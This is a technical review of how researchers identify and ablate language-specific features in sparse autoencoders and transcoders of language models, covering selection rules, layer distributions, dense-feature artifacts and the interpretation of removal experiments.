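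The feature that is active on 60% of French tokens passes easily. Examples in this study average about 40 tokens, so it would be active in practically every French example, and its 2% rate in other languages is far below half of 60%. The 98% condition applies only to the feature's own language, so stray activations in other languages count against it much less than under the label rule.

The researchers applied SAE-LAPE to Llama-3.2-1B, using 40,000 to 120,000 tokens of text in each of 15 languages. The text doesn't have to be parallel. They kept 540 of about two million SAE features, or a little over two per language per layer.

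### Filtering with random tokens

All of these rules need text in several languages, but the method Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026) introduced in *LangFIR* needs text in only one. They noticed that many features active on every sentence of a language respond to punctuation, spacing and other things all languages share. To identify these features, they paired each sentence with a sequence of about the same length, made of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. Such a sequence isn't in any language, so a feature that is reliably active on it is unlikely to be specific to one.

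For each real sentence and each random sequence, they average the residual stream over all tokens and pass the average through an SAE. Let $\rho_j^{\text{lang}}$ be the share of real sentences on which feature $j$ is active, and $\rho_j^{\text{rand}}$ the share of random sequences. The language features are those that pass a threshold $\tau$ on real text, minus those that pass it on random tokens:

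$$S_{\text{spec}} = \{j : \rho_j^{\text{lang}} \ge \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{\text{rand}} \ge \tau\}$$

In their main analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, Wong and colleagues used 100 sentences per language and set $\tau$ to 1. The filter removed nearly all candidates and typically left fewer than five features per language at the layer they analysed. At this threshold, a feature must be active on all 100 real sentences to be included, but it is excluded only if it is also active on all 100 random sequences, so a feature active on 99 of the random sequences could still be kept. This doesn't seem to matter much in practice, since they found that the number of language features was stable for any threshold from 0.8 upwards.

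If we average a sentence's token vectors before encoding, a feature is active on the average vector only if its average pre-activation over the sentence exceeds the cut-off, because the encoder is linear until it applies the cut-off. Suppose the 60% feature has a pre-activation of 5 on the tokens where it is active and −3 on the rest. The average is $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 3 = 1.8$, and the feature counts as active. If the pre-activation on the rest is −10 instead, the average is −1 and the feature counts as inactive. Activation frequency alone therefore doesn't determine whether LangFIR would select a feature.

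### Searching the descriptions

The easiest approach requires no new text. Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each feature in many dictionaries, written by a language model shown the passages where the feature is most active. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues searched these descriptions for language names.

They had first tried another rule on Gemma 2 2B. A program identified the language of each of a feature's top passages, and the feature was labeled with the most common one. This produced too many language features to use. The most common language could account for less than a third of the passages. The program also classified each passage as a whole, although the feature might be active on only one word of it. A feature for a brand name that appeared mostly in German advertisements would therefore count as German.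 Zwirner and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tokens that activate the feature.

A search through feature descriptions can be no better than the descriptions themselves. The SAE-LAPE study tested the descriptions of its own language features by having a second model use them to predict whether each feature would be active on new text. The median accuracy on whole sentences was 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study also includes the descriptions of two last-layer features that SAE-LAPE had labelled English. One is about conversational fragments and filler words, and the other is about the structure of formal writing. Neither contains the word "English", so a search for that word would have missed both. A model that describes features from examples is unlikely to mention English if all the examples are in English.

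English is a problem for most of these methods. Zwirner and colleagues found no English features and explain that nearly all features except those for other languages are active on English tokens. Deng and colleagues left English out of most of their analysis. Using LangFIR, Wong and colleagues found fewer features for English than for other languages, which they attribute to general concepts being mixed up with English inside the model. The random sequences may also contribute. If many vocabulary entries are English words or pieces of them, a real English feature could be active on random tokens, and the filter would remove it.

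| Rule | Condition for the French label | Text needed | The 60% feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy by sequence | None; low entropy means one language dominates | Sequences in known languages | 0.88, looks multilingual |
| Label rule | Active on 3% of all tokens; half of active sequences in French | The same, in known proportions | No label |
| Monolinguality score | Among the top-ranked features for French | Parallel sentences, about 100 per language | Depends on the strength of its rivals |
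| SAE-LAPE | Active on over 10% of tokens and 98% of examples; under half that token frequency in every other language | Tens of thousands of tokens per language | French |
| LangFIR | Active on every French sentence, but not on every random sequence | About 100 French sentences | Depends on its pre-activations |
| Description search | Description contains "French" | None, if descriptions exist | Depends on the description |

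Every rule in the table sorts features by the text that activates them. None uses the decoder vectors, so a feature that detects French input and one that promotes French output can get the same score.

### Single words

A feature that is active only on the German word *Fenster* ("window") would have near-zero entropy across languages, so it would be highly specific to German. But it would be inactive on almost all German text, which makes it a word feature rather than a language feature. Removing it would be more likely to stop the model from writing about windows than from writing German.

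In the first layer of the models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations*, and to a lesser extent in the next two, a feature's strongest activations mostly fall on a single token. The paper suggests that the dictionary has too few features to give every word in five languages its own, so a feature for one word is often weakly active on unrelated words too. These weak activations raise the feature's entropy on the general sample but not on its top 100 sequences, and the two scores differ most in these early layers. Low top-100 entropy in these layers therefore partly reflects differences in vocabulary between languages.

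The frequency conditions in the label rule and SAE-LAPE remove nearly all single-word features. LangFIR removes them too, because no content word appears in every one of 100 sentences. The rule based on top passages does not filter them out, and they probably account for many of the extra features it selects.

But frequency conditions can also remove features that matter. The features that Lindsey and colleagues found for opening quotation marks in French text are active exactly where the model has to determine the language of its next word. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* reports similar features in some of its graphs, though not consistently. Opening quotation marks are a tiny share of French tokens, so these features would fail the 3% condition, the 10% condition and LangFIR's threshold. The rules favour features active throughout a French text over features active only when the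 choice of language is open, and we don't know in advance which kind contributes more to that choice.

### Scripts, shared words and related languages

Of the five languages in *Tracing Multilingual Representations*, only Arabic uses the Arabic script and only Chinese uses Chinese characters, so a feature for either script would get the same score as a feature for the language. Adding Farsi or Urdu, which also activated Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, would help to separate the two for Arabic. The 15 languages in the SAE-LAPE study make it possible to separate script from language in some cases. Bulgarian and Russian both use the Cyrillic alphabet, so a Cyrillic feature would be active on both and count as shared. But Hindi, Thai and Korean each have a script that no other language in the set uses, so the same problem remains for them. A stricter check is to write one language in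 two scripts, as Verma and colleagues did with Hindi.

Languages in the Latin alphabet share many words and word pieces. *Information* is spelled the same in English and French, so a feature that responds to the token alone can't distinguish them. A French feature has to use the earlier words, and there are none at the start of a sequence. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* found that language features were inactive mostly at the start of sequences, especially for French, English and German. Even a perfect French feature would therefore miss some French tokens, and it would miss a larger share of them in short sequences.

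Related languages cause a different error. Suppose a feature responds equally to French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. If French is the only one of the four in the sample, every rule that compares languages would label the feature as French. The label only means that the feature responds more to French than to the other languages in the sample, and in several studies those languages are few and not closely related.

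A rule that averages over all the other languages can select a feature shared by two close relatives, even when both are in the set. In Deng and colleagues' set of ten languages, a feature with a mean activation of 4 on both French and Spanish and zero elsewhere has a $\nu$ of $4 - 4/9 \approx 3.6$ for each. It would outrank a purely French feature with a mean of 3.5. Similarly, in their results for six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature ranked second for French was also one of the top two for Spanish. SAE-LAPE would reject a feature equally active on French and Spanish, because it compares the top language with each of the others separately.

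LangFIR selects features without using data from other languages, and random tokens would do little to filter out a feature that French and Spanish share. When Wong and colleagues checked afterwards in Llama-3.1-8B, the top features for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese were strongly active on their own language and close to zero on the others and on English. That is good evidence of selectivity, but no two of these languages are as close as Spanish and Portuguese.

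### Mixed sentences

In single-language text, the current word and the whole sentence are in the same language, so such text can't show which of the two a feature follows. Deng and colleagues separated them with code-switched text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, and then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They measured the language features on that noun with and without the rest of the sentence. Their main results, again from Gemma 2 2B, are for Spanish sentences ending in a French or Korean noun.

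A French or Korean noun on its own barely activated the Spanish features. After a Spanish sentence it activated them more, though still less than a Spanish noun did. French features were less active on a French noun after a Spanish sentence than on the same noun alone, and likewise for Korean. Both changes were larger in deeper layers. These features therefore respond to context as well as to the word, so they are not just lists of Spanish or French words.

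Both changes were also larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest that this may be because French is more similar to Spanish. French and Spanish belong to the same language family and share an alphabet and many word pieces, while Korean shares none of these with Spanish, so we can't tell from this comparison which similarity matters. Testing Vietnamese nouns would help, since Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to Spanish.

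The result also makes it harder to say which activations are stray. If a Spanish feature is active on a French noun in a Spanish sentence, a rule that judged each word separately would count the activation as an error. But the next word will probably be Spanish, so we would expect this activation from a feature that helps keep the output in Spanish. We would also expect it from a feature that only records that the earlier words were Spanish.

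### The overlap between languages

The revised version of *Tracing Multilingual Representations* uses its label rule to measure how many features languages have in common. If $F_a$ is the set of all features with the label for language $a$, the overlap of $a$ with $b$ is

$$\frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a|} \times 100\%$$

The paper reports that in a model trained on equal parts of the five languages, on average 77% of a non-English language's features are also English features, and pairs of non-English languages overlap by 89%. In a model trained on 90% English, the overlap with English is 84%, and every pair of languages overlaps by more than 78%. The paper concludes that training on more English pushes the other languages towards an English-dominated set of features.

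These figures cannot follow from the rule as the paper states it. A feature's shares over the five languages add up to 1. To count as both French and German, it needs a share of at least 0.5 in each, so both shares must be exactly 0.5 and the feature must never be active on English, Arabic or Chinese. Such an exact tie must be very rare among features active on at least 3% of all tokens, so the overlaps should be close to zero.

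Even many ties couldn't make these figures possible. If more than 78% of the French features are also German and more than 78% are also Arabic, then at least 56% must be French, German and Arabic at once. Each of those features would need three shares of at least 0.5, but a feature's shares can't add up to more than 1.

Either the paper misstates the rule or the calculation contains an error. The calculation may have used the share in the opposite direction, counting a feature as French if it was active on at least half of all French sequences. With 16-token sequences, a feature active on 5% of tokens in every language would be active on about 56% of sequences in each and would get all five labels. High overlaps would then be normal, but the shared features would be ones that respond to any text. This is a guess, and only the code behind the figures could confirm it.

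Until someone explains the discrepancy, the overlaps are not evidence that languages share their language features, or that training on more English makes them converge. This problem doesn't affect the entropy scores, which don't use the labels, or the supernodes in the paper's attribution graphs, which the researchers grouped by hand.

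## Where language features lie and how often they fire

Researchers rarely know how much text a model saw in each language unless they trained it themselves. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* therefore trains nine small models on known shares of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and then trains CLTs on those models.

| Models | Layers | Parameters | Training text | English share |
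|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four in the style of GPT-2 | 12 | 178 million | Web pages | 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% |
| Four small story models | 4 | 69 million | Short stories translated into all five languages | 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% |
| One in the style of GPT-2 | 12 | 178 million | Web pages | 0% |

In every model, the languages other than English split the rest of the training text equally. The 12-layer models learned from about 3.55 billion tokens. At 90% English, each other language supplies 2.5% of them, or about 89 million tokens, compared with 710 million at 20% English. All nine models use the same tokenizer, which the researchers trained on equal amounts of each language, so differences between the mixtures come from the text, not the tokenizer.

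They also trained a CLT on Llama-3.2-1B, as a check on a larger model from outside the project. Because GPU memory was limited, they gave it roughly 8,000 features per layer, a third as many as in the CLTs for their own models.

### The profile across layers

The researchers measured how language-specific each layer is by averaging its features' entropy scores, weighted by how often each feature is active. A feature's score is based on the 100 sequences that activate it most strongly, and is low if they are in one language and high if they cover all five. In the 12-layer models, the average starts low, rises sharply towards the middle layers and falls towards the output. This curve is an upside-down U, although the paper calls it U-shaped. Its shape is about the same for all four training mixtures.

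The paper concludes that early layers work mainly with one language at a time, middle layers represent meaning in a form common to all five, and late layers partly return to a single language to produce the next word. The low start partly reflects the single-word features in the first layers, and the weighting affects what the fall at the end means. Suppose 10 features are active on each token in a late layer, eight with an entropy of 0.9 and two language features with an entropy of 0.1. The weighted average is

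$$\frac{8 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 0.1}{10} = 0.74$$

If each of the five languages has two such features, only 10 of the layer's 24,576 features are language features, and an unweighted average would stay at 0.90. A handful of very active features would be enough to lower the weighted curve, so a fall in it doesn't mean that most late features belong to one language.

Attribution graphs for individual prompts mostly show the same three stages, but function words are an exception. For *It was a piece*, which should continue with *of*, and *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), the features are largely language-specific at every depth. The earliest layers can also differ from the pattern, depending on how the tokenizer splits words. When it keeps words whole, the first layer sometimes already links words with the same meaning in different languages. Arabic words, by contrast, take 1.97 tokens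 on average, compared with 1.53 in English, and the fragments often carry no meaning, so layers up to layer 3 mostly put words back together.

In the 4-layer models, entropy is similar in every layer instead of rising and falling. The paper suggests that the pattern requires a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models were also trained on simple stories instead of web pages, so either depth or training text could explain the difference. Training a 12-layer model on the stories would show which one matters.

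In Llama-3.2-1B, entropy follows the rise and fall until the last layer, where it jumps, even though the three-stage account predicts features for a single language there. The researchers think the jump may come from how they trained the CLT. They found features in this layer with very small activations, which barely affect the reconstruction but strongly affect the score, because the score counts any activation above zero. Recomputing the score without the weakest activations would test this explanation. So far, the evidence for a language-specific last layer comes mainly from models with 178 million parameters.

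### What other dictionaries show about location

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes a different distribution, with no comparable group in the early layers. The 540 language features that SAE-LAPE selected in Llama-3.2-1B lie mostly in the middle to late layers, and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters show a similar trend.

The selection rule probably explains much of this difference. SAE-LAPE's 10% condition excludes the single-word features that lower the entropy of the first CLT layers. The two studies are compatible if early layers contain many features for particular words of a language and features active throughout text in that language mostly appear later.

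SAE-LAPE also found 503 features that belong to more than one language. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages are mostly in early to middle layers, which roughly matches the common middle stage in the CLT study. Features shared by two to eight languages are mostly in middle to late layers, like the single-language features. Languages in the same family generally share more features, with high overlap among the Romance languages and between Russian and Bulgarian. Some late features may therefore serve a group of related languages, which a study of five mostly unrelated languages could easily miss.

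The researchers also multiplied each language feature's decoder vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens the feature directly promotes. Features from shallow layers tended to promote generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while deeper features increasingly promoted tokens of their own language. This calculation leaves out what later layers do with a feature's contribution, so it may misrepresent shallow features.

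Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes an SAE with 16,384 features, trained at layer 28 of 36 in a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. In the version of the model meant to serve all regions equally, about 76% of the features were active across many languages and scripts, 6% were specific to one script and 1.4% to one language. The study covers only one layer, so it can't show how these shares change across layers. But it does show that features shared across languages can far outnumber single-language ones more than three quarters of the way through a model, which fits the calculation above.

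The counts for individual languages are much less reliable. An Irish token activated about 645 features on average, an English token 143 and a Gujarati token 90. At first, 752 of the 941 features that met the criterion for a single language were Irish, because Irish text activates so many features. The researchers then scaled every language to the same total activity, which left 226 language-specific features. Irish and Welsh still accounted for just over half of these, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. Comparing two languages' feature counts can therefore be misleading unless you account for how many features their text activates in total.

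### The model without English

The 12-layer model trained without English has the same rise and fall in entropy as the others, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so a shared middle stage can develop without English. The paper also calls this stage a fundamental property of the architecture, but the result doesn't support that claim, since the 4-layer models have the same general architecture and lack the pattern.

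This bears on a dispute about whether multilingual models work through English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) read predictions out of intermediate layers and found English tokens before tokens of the target language, according to *Tracing Multilingual Representations*. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) also found a bias towards English-like representations, whatever the input language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) instead argues that the common medium may be concepts, not English words. In the middle layer of two 8-billion-parameter models, it found features for grammatical number, gender and tense that many languages share, though it concedes that these concepts are probably biased towards English. The model without English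 supports this view in that it shows shared features don't require English. It provides little evidence about models trained mostly on English, because entropy measures which languages activate a feature, not which language's words the feature resembles. Both sides could be right about the same model, since a feature could be equally active in all five languages and still promote English tokens.

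### What changes when a model learns more of one language

If late layers contain the features for writing particular languages, further training in one language should change those layers most. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* trained separate copies of a multilingual model further on Arabic, Chinese and German. It then continued training the original CLT on each copy's activations and compared every feature's vector before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

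The features in layer 0 barely changed. The largest changes were in the late layers, especially layer 11, the last one. In layer 11, the features whose similarity fell below 0.5 were more likely than before to belong to the language used in the further training. The vectors of the most changed features also became longer. The paper's interpretation is that the model gets better at its weak languages mainly because the features that turn shared meaning into words improve.

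That interpretation fits the layer profile, but the paper doesn't describe two controls that would help test it. Training a copy on more of the original mixture would show whether the last layers change most during any further training, whatever the language. Training the CLT for longer on the unchanged model would show whether feature vectors drift even when the model stays the same. The changes also affected more than one language. In the copy trained on German, for example, Arabic features made up a larger share of the most changed features than before. The researchers estimated these shares from only 10,000 tokens, which they acknowledge is too few for features that are rarely active.

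### How often language features are active

In the 12-layer model trained on equal shares of five languages, each language has a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of its tokens, or about 10% to 20% of all tokens. That is very frequent for a sparse dictionary. If 10 of a layer's 24,576 features are active on a typical token, the average feature is active on 0.04% of tokens. A French feature active on three quarters of French tokens, or 15% of all tokens, would be active almost 370 times as often. Most of the CLT features with an overall frequency above 5% are language features.

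A feature that helps determine the output language would need to be active this often, but a feature that only records the language of the preceding text would be active just as often.

These features appear to track which language the model is writing, not how well it writes. Cohere Labs had Tiny Aya answer 30 open-ended questions in Thai. Some answers were fluent but made up, including one that described Ayutthaya, the former Thai capital, as a television actress from Kolkata. The Thai features were about equally active in good and bad answers (rank correlation 0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.41), though the interval is so wide that the test rules out only a strong relationship. Activity dropped in only one answer, where the model switched out of Thai. We can't tell whether the drop caused the switch. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the Thai features may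 have become less active only because the preceding text was no longer Thai.

### English as the default language

*Tracing Multilingual Representations* reports that dominant languages have fewer high-frequency features than other languages in both the GPT-2-style models and Llama. It suggests that English is a default output language and therefore needs fewer features of its own, an idea it credits to Lindsey and colleagues.

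Suppose a model defaults to English because it gives English words logits 2 points higher than their French equivalents when no language features are active. It would then need no language features to write English, but to write French it would need French features that together raise the French words' logits by more than 2 points relative to the English ones at every position.

The evidence for this is weak. The activation frequencies the paper plots come from the model trained on equal shares of each language, in which English isn't dominant. If English has fewer features in that model too, its share of the training text can't be the reason. A study might also find few English features for at least two other reasons.

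The dictionary's training data may also explain why few English features are found. The SAE-LAPE study also found relatively few in Llama-3.2-1B, but English made up 74% of the text used to train its SAEs. An SAE trained on that much English can learn many narrow English features, each of which fires too rarely to pass the 10% condition. German, Spanish, French and Italian made up the rest of that text, and they too had fewer language features than the ten other languages. A single default language would not explain this, and similarity between languages would not either, because Portuguese is close to Spanish and had more features than any of the five. However, Llama itself may have been trained on more text in those five languages, so the pattern can't show whether the SAE's training data or the model's is responsible. The CLTs were trained on balanced data, but a model trained mostly on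 English may still represent English in finer detail.

The other possible reason is that English text activates fewer features in general. In Tiny Aya, Yoruba tokens each activated about 218 features on average, compared with 143 for English. When fewer features are active per token, fewer are likely to pass any frequency threshold. Dividing each language's count of passing features by its average number of active features would correct for this.

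Two experiments would test the default hypothesis more directly. The first is to switch off all the features for the prompt's language. If English is the default, the model should then write English whether the prompt is French or English. Broken French or a mixture of languages in response to the French prompt would count against the hypothesis. The second is to count language features in models trained on different mixtures. The number of English features should fall steadily as the English share of the training text rises from 20% to 90%, and a model trained on 90% German should have few German features. The researchers have released their models and CLTs, so anyone could count the English features for the four existing mixtures without training anything new.

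### Real units or products of training

Very frequent features are suspicious in a sparse dictionary, which is supposed to describe each token with a few specific features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the most frequent features in SAEs for GPT-2 often include pairs whose decoder vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The less frequent feature in each pair always seemed impossible to interpret. The paper conjectures that training had failed to find a good solution, and that the less frequent feature served to cancel unwanted activations of the other.

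In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense features come from the model or from the training of the SAE. They define dense features as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They took an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions of its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of less frequent features, dense features appeared again. If dense features were only a product of training, they should have returned in both cases.

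They also found opposite pairs, but explained them differently. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so representing a quantity that can be positive or negative takes two features, one for each direction.

Their catalogue of dense features has no category for languages, possibly because they measured the frequencies for some of their SAEs on English web pages, where a feature active on every French token would look rare. The closest parallel is a group of 21 dense features in the last layer that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. If a model can have a dense feature for "the next token starts with M", it could also have one for "the next token is French".

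This is fairly good evidence that dense features reflect something in the model, but not that each one is a meaningful unit. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense features they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. They also note that a set of dense features can together span the directions the model uses without any single feature matching one of them. Three French features that are nearly always active together could therefore be an arbitrary way to divide something the model represents differently. In that case, an experiment that removes all three would be easier to interpret than one that removes just one.

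The number of features a dictionary may use at once can also distort them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data made from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE that could use 11 features at once recovered all 50. When an SAE could use only five, it mixed features that tended to occur together, and when two features rarely occurred together, each absorbed a negative amount of the other. The most frequent features were distorted most. This SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the correct features under the same limit, so training favoured the wrong features.

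Languages seem especially vulnerable to this, because a French feature occurs together with every common French word and almost never with German. If the limit on active features is too low, the dictionary's French feature could include some of the direction for *de* or *est* and a negative amount of the German direction. Adding it to the model would then make German less likely, even if the model's own representation of French had no such effect. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* uses CLTs with a target of only 10 active features, and nobody knows the right number for these models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied SAEs, so CLTs may behave differently.

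A few features in the SAE-LAPE study look like mixtures. One Turkish feature is most active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese feature responds strongly to pieces of Bulgarian words. These could also be real patterns the languages share. Training several dictionaries with different limits on the same model would help tell which, because a French feature that keeps the same decoder vector at every limit is unlikely to be a product of one setting.

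## What removing a language feature shows about cause

The obvious way to test whether a French feature helps make a model write French is to remove it while the model runs and see what changes. What the result proves depends on what we mean by calling a feature "causally responsible" for the output language. There are at least five separate claims:

- Necessity: without the French features, the model no longer writes French, or does so less often.
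- Selectivity: removing them leaves the model's German, Thai and other languages intact.
- Sufficiency: switching them on makes the model write French where it would have written something else.
- Preserved content: the meaning stays the same when the language changes, so *grand* becomes *big* and not *rouge*.
- Contrast with controls: removing other features that are just as active on French text doesn't have the same effect.

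A feature can meet some of these conditions without controlling the output language. Suppose a feature supplies French verb endings. Removing it would damage the model's French and leave its German intact, so the feature would look necessary and selective. But the model would still produce French words, with the wrong verb endings.

Removal can test every claim on the list except sufficiency, for which researchers have to add a feature where it was absent.

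### Removing a unit or a direction

Zeroing a feature means setting its activation to zero and leaving everything else as it was. As Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out, this amounts to subtracting the vector that the feature adds. If feature $i$ has activation $z_i$ and decoder vector $d_i$, the residual stream $x$ becomes

$$x' = x - z_i\,d_i$$

Directional ablation doesn't use the activation at all. It removes everything in $x$ that lies along the feature's decoder vector:

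$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the decoder vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat{d}^{\top}x$, the projection of $x$ onto $\hat{d}$, measures how far $x$ extends in that direction.

Suppose the decoder vector has length 1, the projection of $x$ onto it is 3, and the feature's activation is 2. Zeroing the feature reduces the projection to 1, while directional ablation reduces it to 0. The remaining 1 comes from other features whose decoder vectors point partly the same way, from the dictionary's bias, or from the part of $x$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Later layers read the residual stream, so this remainder can still affect them. Directional ablation therefore tests a direction in the model, whereas zeroing tests only one unit of a particular dictionary. If only directional ablation has a large effect, the direction matters, but the feature may account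 for little of that effect.

The two methods also differ on tokens where the feature is inactive. An English token might have a projection of 0.5, too little to activate the feature. Zeroing the feature changes nothing on that token, whereas directional ablation removes the 0.5.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (the SAE-LAPE study) subtracts a fixed share of the feature's highest recorded activation at every token, even where the feature is inactive, rather than using either method. For example, if the share were 20% and the highest recorded activation were 20, it would subtract 4 at every token.

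| Method | Projection left on the French token (3 before) | Projection left on the English token (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Directional ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting 20% of the maximum | −1 | −3.5 |

Subtracting a fixed amount can push the model strongly in the opposite direction, even on text unrelated to the feature, so it is closer to negative steering than to removing the feature.

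Even a projection of exactly zero isn't always neutral. If the projection is normally about 7 on French text and 4 on text in other languages, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and the model may get worse for that reason alone. Replacing the projection with its average on other languages, much as Quirke and colleagues did with their German neurons, would avoid this.

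### Loss in the target language

The three main studies that remove SAE language features all judge the result by how well the model predicts existing text. For example, they run the model on a French sentence and record the probability it gives to each next token in the sentence. The cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity, which the SAE-LAPE study reports, is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so when perplexity doubles, the loss rises by 0.69.

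Deng and colleagues used directional ablation to remove the top two features for each language, one layer at a time, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in other languages, and the increase varied widely between layers.

Wong and colleagues did the same in Llama-3.1-8B with features that LangFIR had selected, using 100 sentences per language that were not used in the selection. Removing the Portuguese, German, Polish or Chinese features substantially raised the loss on that language and had a negligible effect on the others. The two groups chose features by very different rules, so their agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the rule. But both used the same published SAEs for this model, so the result could still depend on the dictionary.

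Unlike removing the other languages' features, removing the English features barely changed the loss in most layers, so there is no evidence that they are necessary for English. Wong and colleagues suspect that English is mixed up with general concepts. If so, it may be spread over so many features that removing two has little effect. The result would also fit a model that writes English by default.

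For the other languages, loss generally rose more when Wong and colleagues removed features from later layers, though less clearly so for Chinese. They take this as further evidence that language information is concentrated in those layers. The difference may also arise because an early ablation leaves more layers that can recompute from the surrounding words that the text is, for example, Portuguese, and write that information back into the residual stream. Repeating the ablation at every later layer would show how much of the difference is due to this repair.

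### Features that matter more together

In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum of the separate effects. Deng and colleagues call the extra increase on French text synergy and conclude that synergy exists among the features of any language.

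Removing one French feature may change the output little because another is enough to keep the model predicting French. Removing both would then have a large effect, which an experiment that removes features one at a time would badly underestimate.

But loss can produce the same pattern without any interaction between the features. Suppose the only candidates for the next token are a French word and an English one, and the French word's logit is 4 points higher. Each of two French features supplies 2 of those points. The loss on the French word is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the lead:

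| Features removed | Lead of the French word | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.02 | – |
| One | 2 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Removing both French features raises the loss by about three times the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. This could happen even if the features' contributions to the logits add up, because loss rises slowly while the correct token's logit is well above the others and faster as that gap shrinks. For small changes, the loss rises almost linearly, which could be why the effects on Spanish and Japanese text added up. Measuring the change in logits instead of loss would show whether the French features depend on each other.

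### Damage to other languages

If researchers zero a feature that is never active on Thai text, the loss on that text cannot change. Selectivity under zeroing therefore follows from how they chose the feature and is not new evidence. Directional ablation is a stricter test because it can remove part of the model's activations on Thai text even though the feature is inactive there. How much stricter it is depends on the dictionary. Liu and Deng found that in SAEs for Gemma 2, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned. When text doesn't activate such a feature, the model's activations will usually have only a small component along its decoder vector, so we should expect directional ablation to have little effect on that text.

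The result also depends on which languages are compared. In the French experiment, Deng and colleagues found almost no change on Japanese text in any layer, but large changes on Spanish text in some layers. They attribute the changes on Spanish text to features that rank near the top for both French and Spanish. Wong and colleagues' test was easier to pass because no two of the languages they compared are as close as French and Spanish.

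In the SAE-LAPE study, researchers suppressed all of a language's features in Llama-3.2-1B at once, in every layer, by subtracting 20% of each feature's maximum. Perplexity rose mainly in the target language, with relatively little effect on the others. Suppressing language-specific neurons in the same way affected the target language less and other languages more. On these figures, SAE features are more selective than language-specific neurons.

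The researchers also tested the altered model on XWinograd, a set of questions about which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Guessing would get about 50% of them right. The unaltered model answered 81.3% of the English questions correctly.

| Features suppressed in all layers | English accuracy afterwards | Accuracy in the features' own language, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| French | 81.2% | 65.1% → 65.1% |
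| Japanese | 51.7% | 60.0% → 51.7% |
| Portuguese | 51.2% | 66.2% → 51.7% |
| Russian | 57.7% | 59.7% → 55.6% |
| Chinese | 59.2% | 63.9% → 53.0% |

Suppressing the Japanese features lowered the model's English score to chance, while suppressing the French features did not lower its French score. We would expect neither result if the features were selective and necessary for their languages.

"Relatively little effect" on perplexity may understate this damage. The colour scale on the study's perplexity chart goes up to a rise of 1,000, so a rise from 40 to 80 on English text would look small even though the model had become much worse at English. The fixed subtraction is another likely cause of the damage, since it changes the residual stream on English tokens even where the Japanese features are inactive. The damage may therefore result more from this method than from the features.

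When the researchers suppressed features only in layers 3 to 13 of the model's 16 (counting from 0), English accuracy stayed between 79% and 82%, whichever language they targeted. Suppressing a language's own features lowered accuracy by 5.7 points for Portuguese and 4.8 points for French. But Russian accuracy rose by 4.5 points when they suppressed Chinese features, so changes of this size may well be noise.

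### What a fair control would be

None of the three studies reports removing comparable features unrelated to the target language. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing a French feature specifically and how much from losing any strong part of the model's activity on French text.

Zeroing randomly chosen features would be too weak a control, because a typical SAE feature is inactive on almost every token and zeroing it would do almost nothing. Removing a random direction would also change little, because in a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/2,048 of a vector's squared length.

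Liu and Deng used a better design to study a different kind of feature, one whose decoder vector promotes a coherent set of tokens, such as variants of the word "trust". They paired each coherent feature with a control feature from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a matched norm. They then zeroed each feature and measured the change in the logit of the token that the coherent feature most promotes. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the test. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This comparison favours the coherent features because it uses the token they most promote. Still, it shows that removing an equally strong feature can leave a given prediction nearly unchanged.

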